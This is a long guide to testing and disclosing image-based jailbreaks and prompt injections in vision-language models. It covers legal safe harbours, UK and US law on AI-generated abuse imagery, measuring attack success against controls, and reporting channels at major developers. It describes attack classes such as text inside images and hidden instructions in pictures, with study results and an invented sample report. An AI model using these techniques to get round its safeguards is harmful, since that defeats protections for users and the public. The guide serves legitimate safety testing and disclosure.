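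One objection is that criminals would call themselves researchers. The paper responds that the protection depends on conduct, which a court can examine afterwards. Someone who sold the jailbreak or never reported it would lose the protection. This works well for lawsuits, because they come after the event anyway. It works less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide quickly, and a researcher and a criminal may have uploaded the same picture. The paper therefore suggests letting universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance, with access keys that trace any misuse back to the approving body. It acknowledges that this could fail if companies picked only a few partners or excluded critics.

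After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the authors still found its scope ambiguous. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for safe harbours. But Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) again reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Several of the same people wrote the 2025 report, and it draws on the same review of seven companies, which weakens it as confirmation.

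The most concrete development is a standard text that any company can adopt. HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounty programmes (schemes that pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws), published its Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026. An organisation that adopts it agrees to:

- treat good-faith AI research as authorised activity
- refrain from legal action over it
- grant a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service
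- support the researcher if a third party brings a claim over authorised research.

HackerOne's guidance allows testers to probe behaviours including safety bypasses and unintended outputs. This closes the main gap that Longpre and colleagues found, because the guidance now covers images that make a model write prohibited text, even if no security breach occurs.

HackerOne's AI safe harbour binds only organisations whose programmes opt in to it, whereas new programmes get the older safe harbour for conventional software by default. A programme that opts in gets a badge on its page, and only HackerOne's staff can then switch the safe harbour off. Opting in doesn't widen the programme's scope, so if the page lists only a website, testers still don't have permission to attack the company's chatbot. HackerOne lists Anthropic as a customer, but a customer hasn't necessarily adopted the AI safe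 harbour, so testers need to check for the badge.

It also covers only AI systems that the adopting organisation owns or controls, a limit that matters more for AI than for most software. Suppose a furniture shop adopts the safe harbour for an assistant that analyses photographs of rooms and runs on another company's VLM. The shop can authorise attacks on its own application but not on the model, whose developer may see a stream of hostile images and close the shop's account. A tester therefore needs permission from both companies.

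No company can waive the criminal law or another person's rights. Its consent helps against a computer misuse charge, because that charge depends on a lack of authorisation, but is irrelevant to a charge of possessing an illegal image. The commitments HackerOne lists don't include a promise to keep accounts open, so a tester should ask for one separately.

HackerOne recommends that neither side should decide alone whether research was in good faith, and that a company should never withdraw protection retroactively. This addresses the complaint about Meta and Anthropic. But if the two sides can't agree, HackerOne only refers them to best practices and standards and names no arbitrator, so the system depends a good deal on companies wanting to keep researchers' goodwill.

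### When the output itself is illegal

A developer's permission does not make it legal to generate sexual images of children. UK law prohibits making, possessing and distributing such images, and the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that this includes images made with AI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* adds that the law covers images of entirely invented children. A tester who gets a model to produce such an image may therefore commit an offence. Even a failed attempt is risky, because Longpre and colleagues warn that in some jurisdictions it can be illegal to knowingly ask a model for certain content, whatever the reason.

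AISI slightly overstates the law in calling the material illegal "in all contexts", since the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator, have legal defences. These don't help a developer's safety team. The Home Office explains in the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or verify that a fix has worked. They therefore can't follow the usual cycle of testing, fixing and testing again for one of the worst things an image generator can produce. Most have relied on indirect methods, which AISI describes as imperfect.

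### The UK's authorised testers

On 12 November 2025, the UK government proposed giving ministers the power to designate AI developers and child protection charities as authorised testers (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, 2025). The announcement cited figures from one such charity, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), whose reports of AI-generated abuse material rose from 199 in the first ten months of 2024 to 426 in the same months of 2025. Each report is a web page that may hold many images, and the total number of images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560. The number in the most severe category still rose, from 2,621 to 3,086. These figures are stronger evidence that the material is becoming more severe than that its volume has doubled.

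An earlier version of the bill would have allowed tests only for child sexual abuse material. Hanson (2025) explained in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the new version also covered extreme pornography, intimate images made without consent and advice on grooming. The new version became law as sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. Other sections create new risks for testers, and the Act gives them different starting dates.

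| Section | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 72 | Makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, with up to five years in prison | Not yet in force |
| 75 | Extends the crime of possessing a "paedophile manual" to guidance on creating such images | Not yet in force |
| 99 | Makes it a crime to make or supply a generator of fake intimate images | In force since 29 June 2026 |
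| 111 | Lets the Secretary of State create a defence for authorised testers | Power in force since 29 June 2026 |
| 112 | Lists the crimes the defence can cover | In force since 29 June 2026 |

Before section 111 protects a tester, ministers must make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and the Secretary of State must then authorise that tester. Until both steps are complete, the ordinary offences apply in full. The tests must aim to find out whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether someone made or adapted it for that purpose.

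The Act doesn't limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation. The UK government's memorandum mentions developers, charities, and officials in the Home Office and other departments. AISI expects ministers to authorise only "a small number of organisations". A university laboratory could presumably apply, but an independent researcher shouldn't count on being authorised.

Most of the safeguards haven't been settled yet, and the scheme's safety will depend almost entirely on their details. The Act lets ministers attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and make breaching the conditions a crime punishable by a fine, but it doesn't specify what the conditions must be. The government promised to convene experts in AI and child safety to work out how to prevent leaks, protect sensitive data and look after the researchers. AISI says the testing itself will also have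 clear limits.

The section 112 defence for authorised testers can cover only the crimes listed in that section. The list includes creating a fake intimate image of an adult, but not the section 99 crime of making or supplying a tool for generating such images. A tester who retrained an open-weight model to see whether its safeguards survived might therefore need a different defence. Section 99 has its own defences, including one for people who took all reasonable steps to stop anyone using the tool to make images without consent. Ministers can also add crimes to the section 112 list.

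Once Section 75 is in force, a written report that explained how to get sexual images of children out of a model might itself be an illegal item. A legitimate reason for having it is a defence, but the person charged has to prove it. Testers should keep working instructions of this kind out of their notes unless their authorisation covers them.

Critics object that the scheme is voluntary. The children's charity NSPCC supports it but wants testing to be mandatory, The Decoder reports. The charity has a point, since a developer that would rather not know what testing would find can decline to apply. Even mandatory tests would miss a lot. AISI notes that checks before release can't fully prevent misuse, particularly of open-weight models, which offenders can run and modify on their own machines.

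### How US law compares

US federal law also covers AI-made images, including computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from a real child in a sexual act and images altered to show an identifiable child. A separate obscenity statute covers images of children who don't exist. Constitutional rights make the limits of US law less certain than those of British law. In *United States v. Anderegg* (2025), a federal trial judge dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images at home but kept the charges for producing and distributing them, and the government appealed. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) examines how the US and British legal systems differ. The dismissal in *Anderegg* is no reassurance for testers, because a test that generates an image is closer to production than to private possession, and attaching the image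 to a report could be distribution.

The main federal statute has a narrow defence for people who come across such material, but none for testing. The defence applies to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. It covers only possession charges, so it would be little use to a red team that set out to generate the images.

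Longpre and colleagues proposed that governments create safe harbours for responsible red teaming of illegal content. They thought a policy statement like the Justice Department's might be enough, but that a guarantee could require a statute. A statute seems better, because a policy can change with the administration and few researchers would risk a criminal record by relying on one. Section 111 is an example of how to write such a law, though it leaves the hardest decisions for later.

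### Reporting without passing on the material

Most advice on reporting flaws tells the finder to attach evidence. This is dangerous when the evidence is child sexual abuse material, since every copy sent to a developer may be another offence. The form for FLARE-AI, the proposed shared reporting system, first requires reporters to state whether their finding involves such material. If it does, the form directs them to the authorities and won't accept the content. This keeps the material off FLARE-AI's servers and away from every developer that would otherwise receive the report.

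The drawback is that the developer may not learn about the flaw in its model. A tester can usually solve this by sending the developer a short message that gives the time, product and model version and names the authority that has the report. The message should not include the image or the method.

People who come across such an image by accident should stop at once. They shouldn't repeat the request, take a screenshot, or send the file to a colleague. In the United States they can report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and in Britain to the police or the IWF. They should ask the authority and a lawyer what to do with the file, because both deleting it and keeping it can cause trouble. US law also requires online service providers to report apparent abuse material when they learn of it, so the developer may have referred the account to the authorities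 before the tester contacts it. A dated note written straight away will help the tester explain what happened.

### What to have in writing before testing

A tester should be able to produce the following documents on request, with dated copies of any web pages, since companies change their policies:

- Permission from every company whose system the test will touch, including the developer of an underlying model and any hosting service that restricts such tests.
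- A safe harbour that mentions jailbreaks, safety bypasses or model behaviour as well as security vulnerabilities.
- A scope that names the products, versions and kinds of input, and states which categories of harm are off limits. "The chatbot" is too vague if it also accepts images and audio.
- A statement that the company authorises the access for the purposes of computer misuse law, will not bring a claim over circumvention, and waives the terms of service that would prohibit the test.
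- The account names the testers will use, a commitment not to close them over authorised work, and a named person who can restore them quickly if an automatic system does.
- An agreed way to settle disputes about good faith, and a promise that the company will not withdraw protection for work already done.
- Confirmation from the tester's employer or university that it knows about the work and will pay for legal help.
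- Consent from any adult whose likeness the test will use, covering the kind of image and when the team will delete it.
- A lawyer's view of the law in each country where the testers work or the outputs will be stored.
- For sexual images of children, either a specific legal authorisation with its conditions, or a flat ban on testing for them. In both cases the team needs a one-page instruction on accidental discoveries, with the authority's contact details already filled in.

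## Finding a vulnerability and showing that it is real

A single harmful-looking answer to a picture is weak evidence of a vulnerability. The model might have answered the same way without the picture, it might do so only once in fifty attempts, or the answer might sound dangerous but contain nothing useful. To show that the vulnerability is real, the tester has to compare how often the model produces prohibited content with and without the attack. Some benchmark designers call the difference between these two rates the resilience gap.

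### The procedure

1. Write down what access the attacker has. Someone with an ordinary account can do much less than someone with a downloaded copy of the model or a live view of its safety classifiers.
2. Choose the requests and define success before running the attack. Testers who keep only the requests on which the attack has already worked will overstate its success rate.
3. Run every request without the attack, using a control that differs from the attack in as few respects as possible.
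4. Run the same requests with the attack, using the same settings and the same number of attempts.
5. Judge all the answers by one rule, without telling the judge which answers came from the attack.
6. Have people grade a sample of the same answers, and compare their grades with the judge's.
7. Repeat the whole comparison, on another day if the model is a hosted service.
8. Record the model version, the access route, the date and time, the settings and the full answers, leaving out anything that is illegal to keep.

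The first two steps are easy to skip because they produce no data. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, explain why they matter. An attack success rate estimates a probability, and nobody can interpret it without knowing what counted as success, which pool of requests the testers drew from, and what the attacker could do. They compare careless use of these rates to a medical trial that sets two-year survival on a new drug against three-year survival on the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but comparing them doesn't reliably show which drug works better.

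The number of attempts causes the same problem. Suppose an attack works on 2% of single attempts. If the attempts are independent, someone who tries 50 times will succeed at least once about 64% of the time. A tester who makes one attempt without the picture and 50 with it will therefore mistake the effect of the extra attempts for the effect of the picture. Repeated attempts at one request also don't count as extra requests. A hundred requests tried five times each give 500 answers, but if the model is weak on a subject, all five answers to a request on that subject will tend to go wrong.

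The right control depends on the class of attack.

| Class of attack | Control | What a difference would show |
|---|---|---|
| Text shown inside images | The same words, typed | Safeguards are weaker for words in a picture |
| Images altered imperceptibly | The original picture with the same text | The alteration matters, and not just the presence of a picture |
| Requests divided between image and text | The complete request, typed | Dividing the request hides its purpose |
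| Audio | A typed transcript | Safeguards are weaker for sound |
| Instructions hidden in third-party images | The same picture without the instructions | The instructions change what the assistant does |

### How far to trust an automated judge

Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow and exposes people to unpleasant material, so most researchers use an AI model as the judge. These judges usually agree well with human graders on ordinary test sets, but they do much worse on answers from models under attack, which can be garbled or written in an unusual style.

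In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers prompted four open-weight language models in five ways, from plain harmful requests to automated attacks. People then graded 6,642 answers that an AI judge had flagged as harmful, using a five-level scale from explicit refusal to full compliance. The researchers counted partial compliance, the middle level, as harmful. By that standard, only 1,437 of the flagged answers, about 22%, were harmful. Four other published judges, tested on equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, did only slightly better than chance on average.

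The 22% figure is not a typical error rate for a judge, because the researchers sent only flagged answers to the graders. One of the attacks can also make up to 10,000 attempts at a single request, which gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 safe answers about 92% of the time. An attack that makes many attempts can therefore appear to succeed even if the model never produces anything harmful. All the prompts in this work were text only, and there is no obvious reason to expect judges to do better on answers about pictures.

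### A constructed example of correcting for the judge's errors

In this hypothetical example, a tester sends a model 100 harmful requests as text, then sends the same 100 with an adversarial image. An automated judge flags 7% of the answers as unsafe without the image and 22% with it. People checked the judge on other answers and found that it wrongly flags 5% of safe answers (its false alarm rate) and catches 90% of unsafe ones (its detection rate).

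The flagged answers are a mixture of unsafe answers that the judge caught and safe answers that it flagged by mistake:

flagged rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false alarm rate

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Without the image, this is (7 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about 2.4%. With the image, it is (22 − 5) / (90 − 5), or 20%. Counting confirms the second result. If 20 of the 100 answers are unsafe, the judge correctly flags 18 of them and wrongly flags 4 of the 80 safe ones, for 22 flags in total.

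*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. The paper also gives a formula for the sampling error. The approximate 95% margins below use the simple version of that formula.

| | Without the image | With the image |
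|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 7% | 22% |
| Corrected rate | 2.4% | 20% |
| Margin if the judge's error rates are known exactly | ±5.9 points | ±9.6 points |
| Margin if they come from 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers graded by people | ±7.7 points | ±10.5 points |

Even if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly, the true rate could be anywhere from zero to about 8% without the image and from about 10% to 30% with it. The estimated difference is 17.6 points, with a margin of about 11. The image therefore very probably has an effect, but it could add anywhere from about 7 to 28 points. Claiming that the image makes the model "eight times" as dangerous would also be a mistake, because the baseline could be close to zero, which leaves the ratio highly uncertain. Testing four times as many requests would halve the part of the margin that comes from sampling requests.

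Dividing by the gap between the two rates, here 0.85, also magnifies the sampling error, and the error grows more with a weak judge. In one example, Lee and colleagues assume a judge with a 30% false alarm rate and a 90% detection rate. If the judge flags 30% of answers, the tester needs about 200 human-graded answers to get an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, even with unlimited test answers.

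The problem is more serious if the judge's error rates differ with and without the image. Suppose that the adversarial image makes the model ramble, and that the judge wrongly flags 20% of the safe but rambling answers instead of 5%. The true rate with the image is then (22 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 2.9%, so nearly all of the apparent effect comes from the judge's errors, which the tester could not detect from the flagged rates alone.

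*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real data. The paper compares two models on exam questions, using one estimate of the judge's error rates for both. On one subject, the judge was much better at grading one model's answers than the other's, and the corrected comparison ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. The same arithmetic applies to comparing two ways of prompting one model. The paper recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model. For a jailbreak test, this means that people should grade a sample of answers from each condition.

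For a test this small, it may be simpler to have people grade all 200 answers. The correction is more useful when there are thousands of answers, or when the material is bad enough that as few people as possible should see it.

### Are images more effective than text?

In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2025) tested this directly on four leading models of the time. They work at Appen, a company that supplies data and human evaluation for AI. Twenty-six red teamers wrote 363 pairs of adversarial prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behaviour. Each pair had one prompt with an image and an equivalent in text alone. In May and June 2025 the team sent all 726 prompts to each model through public APIs, which produced 2,904 answers. Seventeen annotators, who didn't know which model or type of prompt had produced an answer, gave 47,408 harm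 ratings on a five-point scale.

The overall success rate was 31% with images and 35% with text alone, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They describe the rate as the share of prompts that drew at least one harmful response, but their figures match the share of ratings above "not at all harmful", so even a "mildly harmful" rating counts as a success. The table also gives the rates under a stricter threshold, calculated from their published counts.

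| Model | Any harm, with image | Any harm, text only | Moderate harm or worse, with image | Moderate harm or worse, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 30% | 6% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 7% | 14% | 3% | 9% |
| Pixtral 12B | 61% | 64% | 52% | 55% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 45% | 32% | 36% | 26% |
| All four | 31% | 35% | 24% | 28% |

The stricter threshold lowers every rate but doesn't change which type of prompt worked better on any model. The differences between models are more informative than the average. Images made attacks much less effective on GPT-4o and clearly more effective on Qwen VL Plus, so a tester can't assume in advance which type of input a model is more vulnerable to.

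The design has many features of a good test, including matched pairs, blind human grading and a record of dates and access routes, but it has two limits. First, both versions of each prompt used an attack strategy, such as role play, so comparing them isolates the effect of the image but leaves the effect of the strategy unmeasured. Second, 211 of the 363 image prompts had the harmful words typed next to a harmless picture. Only 89 put the words inside the image, and only 63 combined a harmful picture with harmless text. Models seem to refuse harmful words much more reliably than harmful pictures, as Li and colleagues found, so an average drawn mostly from prompts with typed harmful words may understate what harmful pictures can do.

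The gap between images and text also changed with new model releases. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) tested a successor of each model with the same prompts. The success rate with images rose from 9% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, while the text-only rate fell from 30% to 26%. The follow-up gives slightly different figures for some of the older models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 19% with images and 20% without, so the gap almost disappeared for that model too. Both newer models refused less often than their predecessors, which probably explains part of the rise. Some of it could also come from the graders, since 17 people rated the first round and 12 the second. Anyone who concluded from the 2025 result that images were the safer input for GPT models would have been wrong about GPT-5.

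### Disturbing an answer and controlling it

An altered image can change a model's answer without making the model do what the attacker wants. Liu and Lao (2026) measured these two effects separately in *VisInject*. They chose seven target phrases, such as an instruction to visit a website, and made imperceptibly altered versions of seven pictures to try to plant those phrases in a model's answer. They then asked four small open-weight models ordinary questions about the original and altered pictures, which gave 6,615 pairs of answers to compare.

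| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The wording of the answer changed noticeably, by a text-similarity measure | 66.4% |
| The content changed substantially or completely, according to an AI judge | 46.6% |
| The answer contained anything related to the target phrase | 0.756% (50 pairs) |
| The target phrase appeared word for word or nearly so | 0.030% (2 pairs) |

Liu and Lao also cite a literal success rate of about 0.2%, which matches the rate for the website phrase (2 of 945 pairs), the only phrase that ever appeared. By either figure, the attack almost never delivers the attacker's message, but a tester who counted every changed answer as a success would report that it works about two-thirds of the time.

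One of the four models, BLIP-2, showed no change in any of its 2,205 pairs. According to Liu and Lao's appendix, it merely repeated the question for both the original and the altered pictures. They suggest that its design may filter out the alterations, but this looks more like a failed control than a sign of robustness, because BLIP-2 gave no answers that the alterations could have changed. Without BLIP-2, more than 99% of the remaining answers changed, but only about 1.1% contained anything related to the target, so the alterations still disrupted answers far more often than they steered them.

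The check on the judge was also weaker than the paper's term "human labeller" suggests, because the labeller was another AI model, Claude Opus 4.7. It agreed fairly well with the judge, which if anything missed a few weak successes, but two AI models may make the same mistakes.

Liu and Lao tried their most successful image on GPT-4o once, uploading it by hand to the ChatGPT website. GPT-4o identified the distortion, read the original text correctly and didn't produce the target phrase. They cite this result in defending the release of their data, but they didn't keep the transcript, so nobody can check it. One failure is also weak evidence, since an attack with a 50% success rate would fail a single attempt half the time. Even 100 failures in 100 independent attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3%.

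The results cover one combination of attack methods on models with fewer than four billion parameters, so they don't establish that images are generally a poor way to deliver instructions. They do show that researchers reporting a prompt injection need to measure whether the assistant followed the hidden instruction.

### Testing whether an attack transfers

A tester who has confirmed an attack on one model needs to know whether it works on others. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 40 open-weight models and found that optimised images rarely transferred between models, even those sharing an image encoder, unless the models were "highly similar". By contrast, *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues), a later AAAI conference paper, reported that images optimised for one encoder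 also worked on nine other models, and attributed this to shared visual representations.

The two groups used different attacks, so both may be right. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't claim that transfer is impossible, and Yang and colleagues don't show that all nine models use the same encoder. For now, testers can't predict from a list of a model's parts whether a new attack will work on it, so they have to try it.

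How many developers need to hear about the finding depends on whether the attack works on other models and why. If it works on only one model, one developer can fix it, and telling twenty others would spread the details to people who don't need them and make a leak more likely. If it works because many products use the same encoder, a report to one company leaves the rest exposed. The other companies might learn of the problem only when the first announces its fix or the researcher publishes, and by then attackers would know too. The developer of the encoder would also need a report, even if it doesn't sell a chatbot.

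A transfer test should use the same procedure as the original test, with a separate baseline for each model. If an attack draws harmful answers to 20% of requests on every model, it hasn't necessarily transferred to a model that gives harmful answers to 18% of them without the attack. The tester also needs permission to test each additional service. If permission isn't available, the report should describe the model as untested, because calling it unaffected would give its developer a reason to do nothing.

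### Common errors

Many testers count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success. But a model can respond without refusing and still give nothing harmful, by changing the subject, misreading the picture or offering general safety advice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* classifies an answer that seems to engage with the request but redirects it or avoids complying as an indirect refusal, and counts it as harmless. Testers also have to decide how to count answers that comply but are wrong. The graders in that work counted a willing answer as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice. This is reasonable for measuring whether safety training holds, but it doesn't show that the answer would help a criminal. For weapons or cyberattacks, where that matters more, an expert has to check whether the content would work. Testers should report whether their success rate measures failures of safety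 training or answers that would help a criminal.

Another error is to test an outdated version. Companies often update or withdraw hosted models without notice, and the results from Ford and colleagues show how much a new model can change the rates in either direction. A paper may take months to write, and by then its main result may describe a model that is no longer available. Before reporting a flaw, the tester should rerun at least part of the comparison on the current version and give the dates of both tests. If a service offers both fixed, dated versions and a general name that always leads to the newest one, the tester should use a dated version. If the attack no longer works, the finding may still be worth reporting, because the developer may not know why it stopped working.

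Testers also confuse the bare model with the deployed product. Yang and colleagues complain that many jailbreak studies ignore the content filters around most deployed systems. OpenAI's best jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol worked with blocking switched off but failed completely against the strengthened safeguards. A result from downloaded weights or an unfiltered API is therefore weak evidence of what a user of the company's app could get.

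The reverse mistake is to test only the app and conclude that the model is safe. A filter may have blocked the answers, and another company may offer the same model without that filter. Apps may also resize or compress uploaded images, which can disrupt an imperceptible alteration before the model receives it. The tester should therefore name the exact product and access route and, if possible, say whether the model refused or a filter blocked the answer. Retraining the model and adjusting a filter are different jobs, often done by different teams.

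## Reporting a finding to those who can fix it

A tester who has confirmed a flaw has to describe it well enough for the developer to reproduce it, which is often difficult with AI models. Brown and Jaycox (2024) report in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that, in Google's first year of handling such reports, staff sometimes couldn't reproduce the behaviour even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. They then couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the model misbehaved only about once in a hundred attempts.

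### What a usable report contains

The developers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted for FLARE-AI, the proposed shared reporting system, said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, the version, the access route and the reporter's location, because one model can reach people through many products and the law differs between countries. Most forms collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to a free-text box. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the finding or is about to, since this affects how urgently they must act. Of the 12 reporting systems in the survey, only those of CERT/CC and Google collect this information. Reporters should therefore supply all these details without being asked.

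The specimen below describes an invented jailbreak of an invented model.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | Tarnfield Vision 3 helps with fraud far more often when the request is a picture of text than when it is typed |
| Model and version | Tarnfield Vision 3, the fixed version dated 2 September 2026 |
| Access route | Paid API with the default filters on; phone app untested |
| Conditions | 12 October 2026, 09:00 to 11:30 UTC, from Ireland; default settings; a new conversation for each request |
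| Class of attack | Text shown inside images; needs only an ordinary account |
| Test | 120 requests for help with fraud, chosen in advance; one attempt with each request typed and one with the same words in a picture |
| Success rate | Typed: 4 of 120 (3%). Picture: 31 of 120 (26%). On 19 October, a repeat gave 5 and 28 |
| Grading | Two people read every answer without knowing which version of the request produced it, and counted only answers a fraudster could use |
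| Harm | Ready-to-send messages that impersonate banks; no known use against real people |
| Evidence | Conversation identifiers for all 480 answers; ten sample answers with the usable wording removed; test pictures available through a secure channel |
| Other systems | One rival model showed no clear difference (5 typed, 7 picture). Another company's shopping assistant runs on Tarnfield Vision 3 and is untested |
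| Possible fix | Extract the text from uploaded pictures and apply the filter for typed requests |
| Publication | Nothing public; no other company informed; the tester hopes to publish and will discuss timing |
| Permission and contact | Copy of Tarnfield's safe harbour dated 1 October 2026; name, email address and encryption key |

Tarnfield's staff need the success rate to know how many times to try. At 26%, someone who picks ten of the test pictures at random has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. At 1%, they would need about 300 attempts for the same chance, and might reasonably give up long before then. The typed control is just as important, because without it the staff might conclude that the model is simply weak on fraud and send the report to the wrong team.

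The developer needs the inputs to reproduce the flaw but rarely needs the full harmful answers, which may pass through a shared inbox or an outside support company before they reach a specialist. The tester can replace the dangerous parts of those answers with a short description, such as "names a bank and asks for a passcode". The test pictures are also sensitive because they are the attack, so the tester should hold them back until a person has replied and agreed on a secure way to send them. Material that is illegal to possess needs different handling and should never go into an ordinary report.

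Conversation identifiers also help to show that the report is genuine. The developer can look them up in its logs, which won't contain matching conversations if a language model invented the results. In October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source bug bounty after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Some companies also require reporters to disclose any use of AI in writing the report.

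### How many companies accept jailbreak reports

Many companies have no channel for receiving such a report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They chose the vendors from the market research company Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories, because many firms call themselves AI companies with little basis. They searched for each vendor's policy on the main bug bounty platforms, in the standard file where websites post their security contacts, and on the vendor's own site.

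Of 264 vendors, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel that the researchers could find. The other 168 had at least a contact address, but only 48 vendors, or 18% of the total, mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Among companies that provide AI models, only 8% had no channel, and 48% mentioned AI issues. At the other extreme, 68% of companies selling data science platforms had no channel.

The researchers next sorted the AI issues in the policies by whether the vendor accepted or excluded them. Two researchers independently coded 100 passages and agreed closely, and one then coded the rest. In the selected counts below, model extraction means copying a model's parameters or abilities through its public interface, and hallucination means stating something false as if it were true.

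| Issue | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages are based on only the 11 vendors that took a position on jailbreaks. If one of the eight that excluded them had accepted them instead, the share accepting them would have risen from 27% to 36%. The categories also overlap. A picture that makes a chatbot write hate speech could count as a jailbreak at one company and as harmful output at another. Harmful output is more likely to be accepted, so a reporter should check both categories.

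Vendors readily accept reports of attacks that take something from them or their customers, such as data or a valuable model, but are much less willing to accept reports about what a model says. Yet when Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public AI incidents, most of the incidents concerned content safety. Eight vendors excluded AI issues for lack of demonstrable impact, which was the most common reason. Seven said the behaviour was expected of the model, and five said they couldn't reproduce such issues reliably. A good test can answer the objections about impact and reproducibility, but it can't change a vendor's view of what its model is supposed to do.

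Piao and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, but the policies date from August 2025 or earlier. Some of the largest developers have changed their programmes since then.

### Channels at five large developers

**OpenAI** opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for misuse risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, but it excludes jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). For those, OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and invites researchers to apply when one opens. It may also consider a flaw outside the listed categories if the flaw gives a direct path to user harm and has a discrete fix, so the "possible fix" line in the specimen could decide whether OpenAI looks at a report. OpenAI also has a separate form for reporting harmful content, but it doesn't pay for these reports.

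The bounty does accept prompt injections by third parties, which would include instructions hidden in a picture, if an attacker can hijack a victim's AI agent at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it is a poor measure of harm. An injection that works 26% of the time would not qualify, even though it would hijack about 260 of every 1,000 agents that read the picture. OpenAI raised its top bug bounty payout to $172,000 in November 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Terms change often enough that researchers should reread the scope on the day they submit a report.

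Anthropic has several reporting channels with different terms. Researchers must apply to join its model safety bounty, and those accepted must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Its ordinary security disclosure policy lets researchers tell other companies about similar vulnerabilities. A newer programme on HackerOne accepts possible cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, report that anyone can submit to this programme without a non-disclosure agreement, though it pays nothing. They would like Anthropic to open a similar channel for chemical, biological and other jailbreaks, because researchers who find these currently have a much worse way to report them than those who find cyber jailbreaks.

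Google launched a dedicated AI bounty in October 2025. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues are out of scope, and that Google wants people to report them through buttons in its products. However, the bounty covers attacks that alter a victim's account or leak sensitive data without the user's approval. A tester who makes an assistant forward someone's email by hiding instructions in a picture should therefore report the leak, and mention the instructions only as its cause.

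Meta also excludes jailbreaks and content issues from its disclosure programme, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Yet Piao and colleagues ranked Meta among the nine vendors that most actively supported AI vulnerability reports. These findings may be compatible, because a company can pay well for reports of AI bugs that expose user data and still exclude jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, excludes "model issues" from its bounty and directs them to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper has used that address, with discouraging results.

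### Google's reasons and the reply

Brown and Jaycox gave three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are duplicates. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks for any model, so it may be impossible to stop them all. They accepted that jailbreaks do real harm, and said Google planned grants for selected researchers to study them. When Google launched the new bounty ten months later, it still considered a reward programme the wrong format for content problems.

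Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. They dispute Google's claim that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, because some defences can learn to block a whole class of attack from a few examples. When they tried the reporting buttons that Google recommends, marking an answer as unsafe produced no acknowledgement and no way to track the report. A second form, for unlawful content, warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to describe the method used to get the answer, which a developer needs to know to fix the problem.

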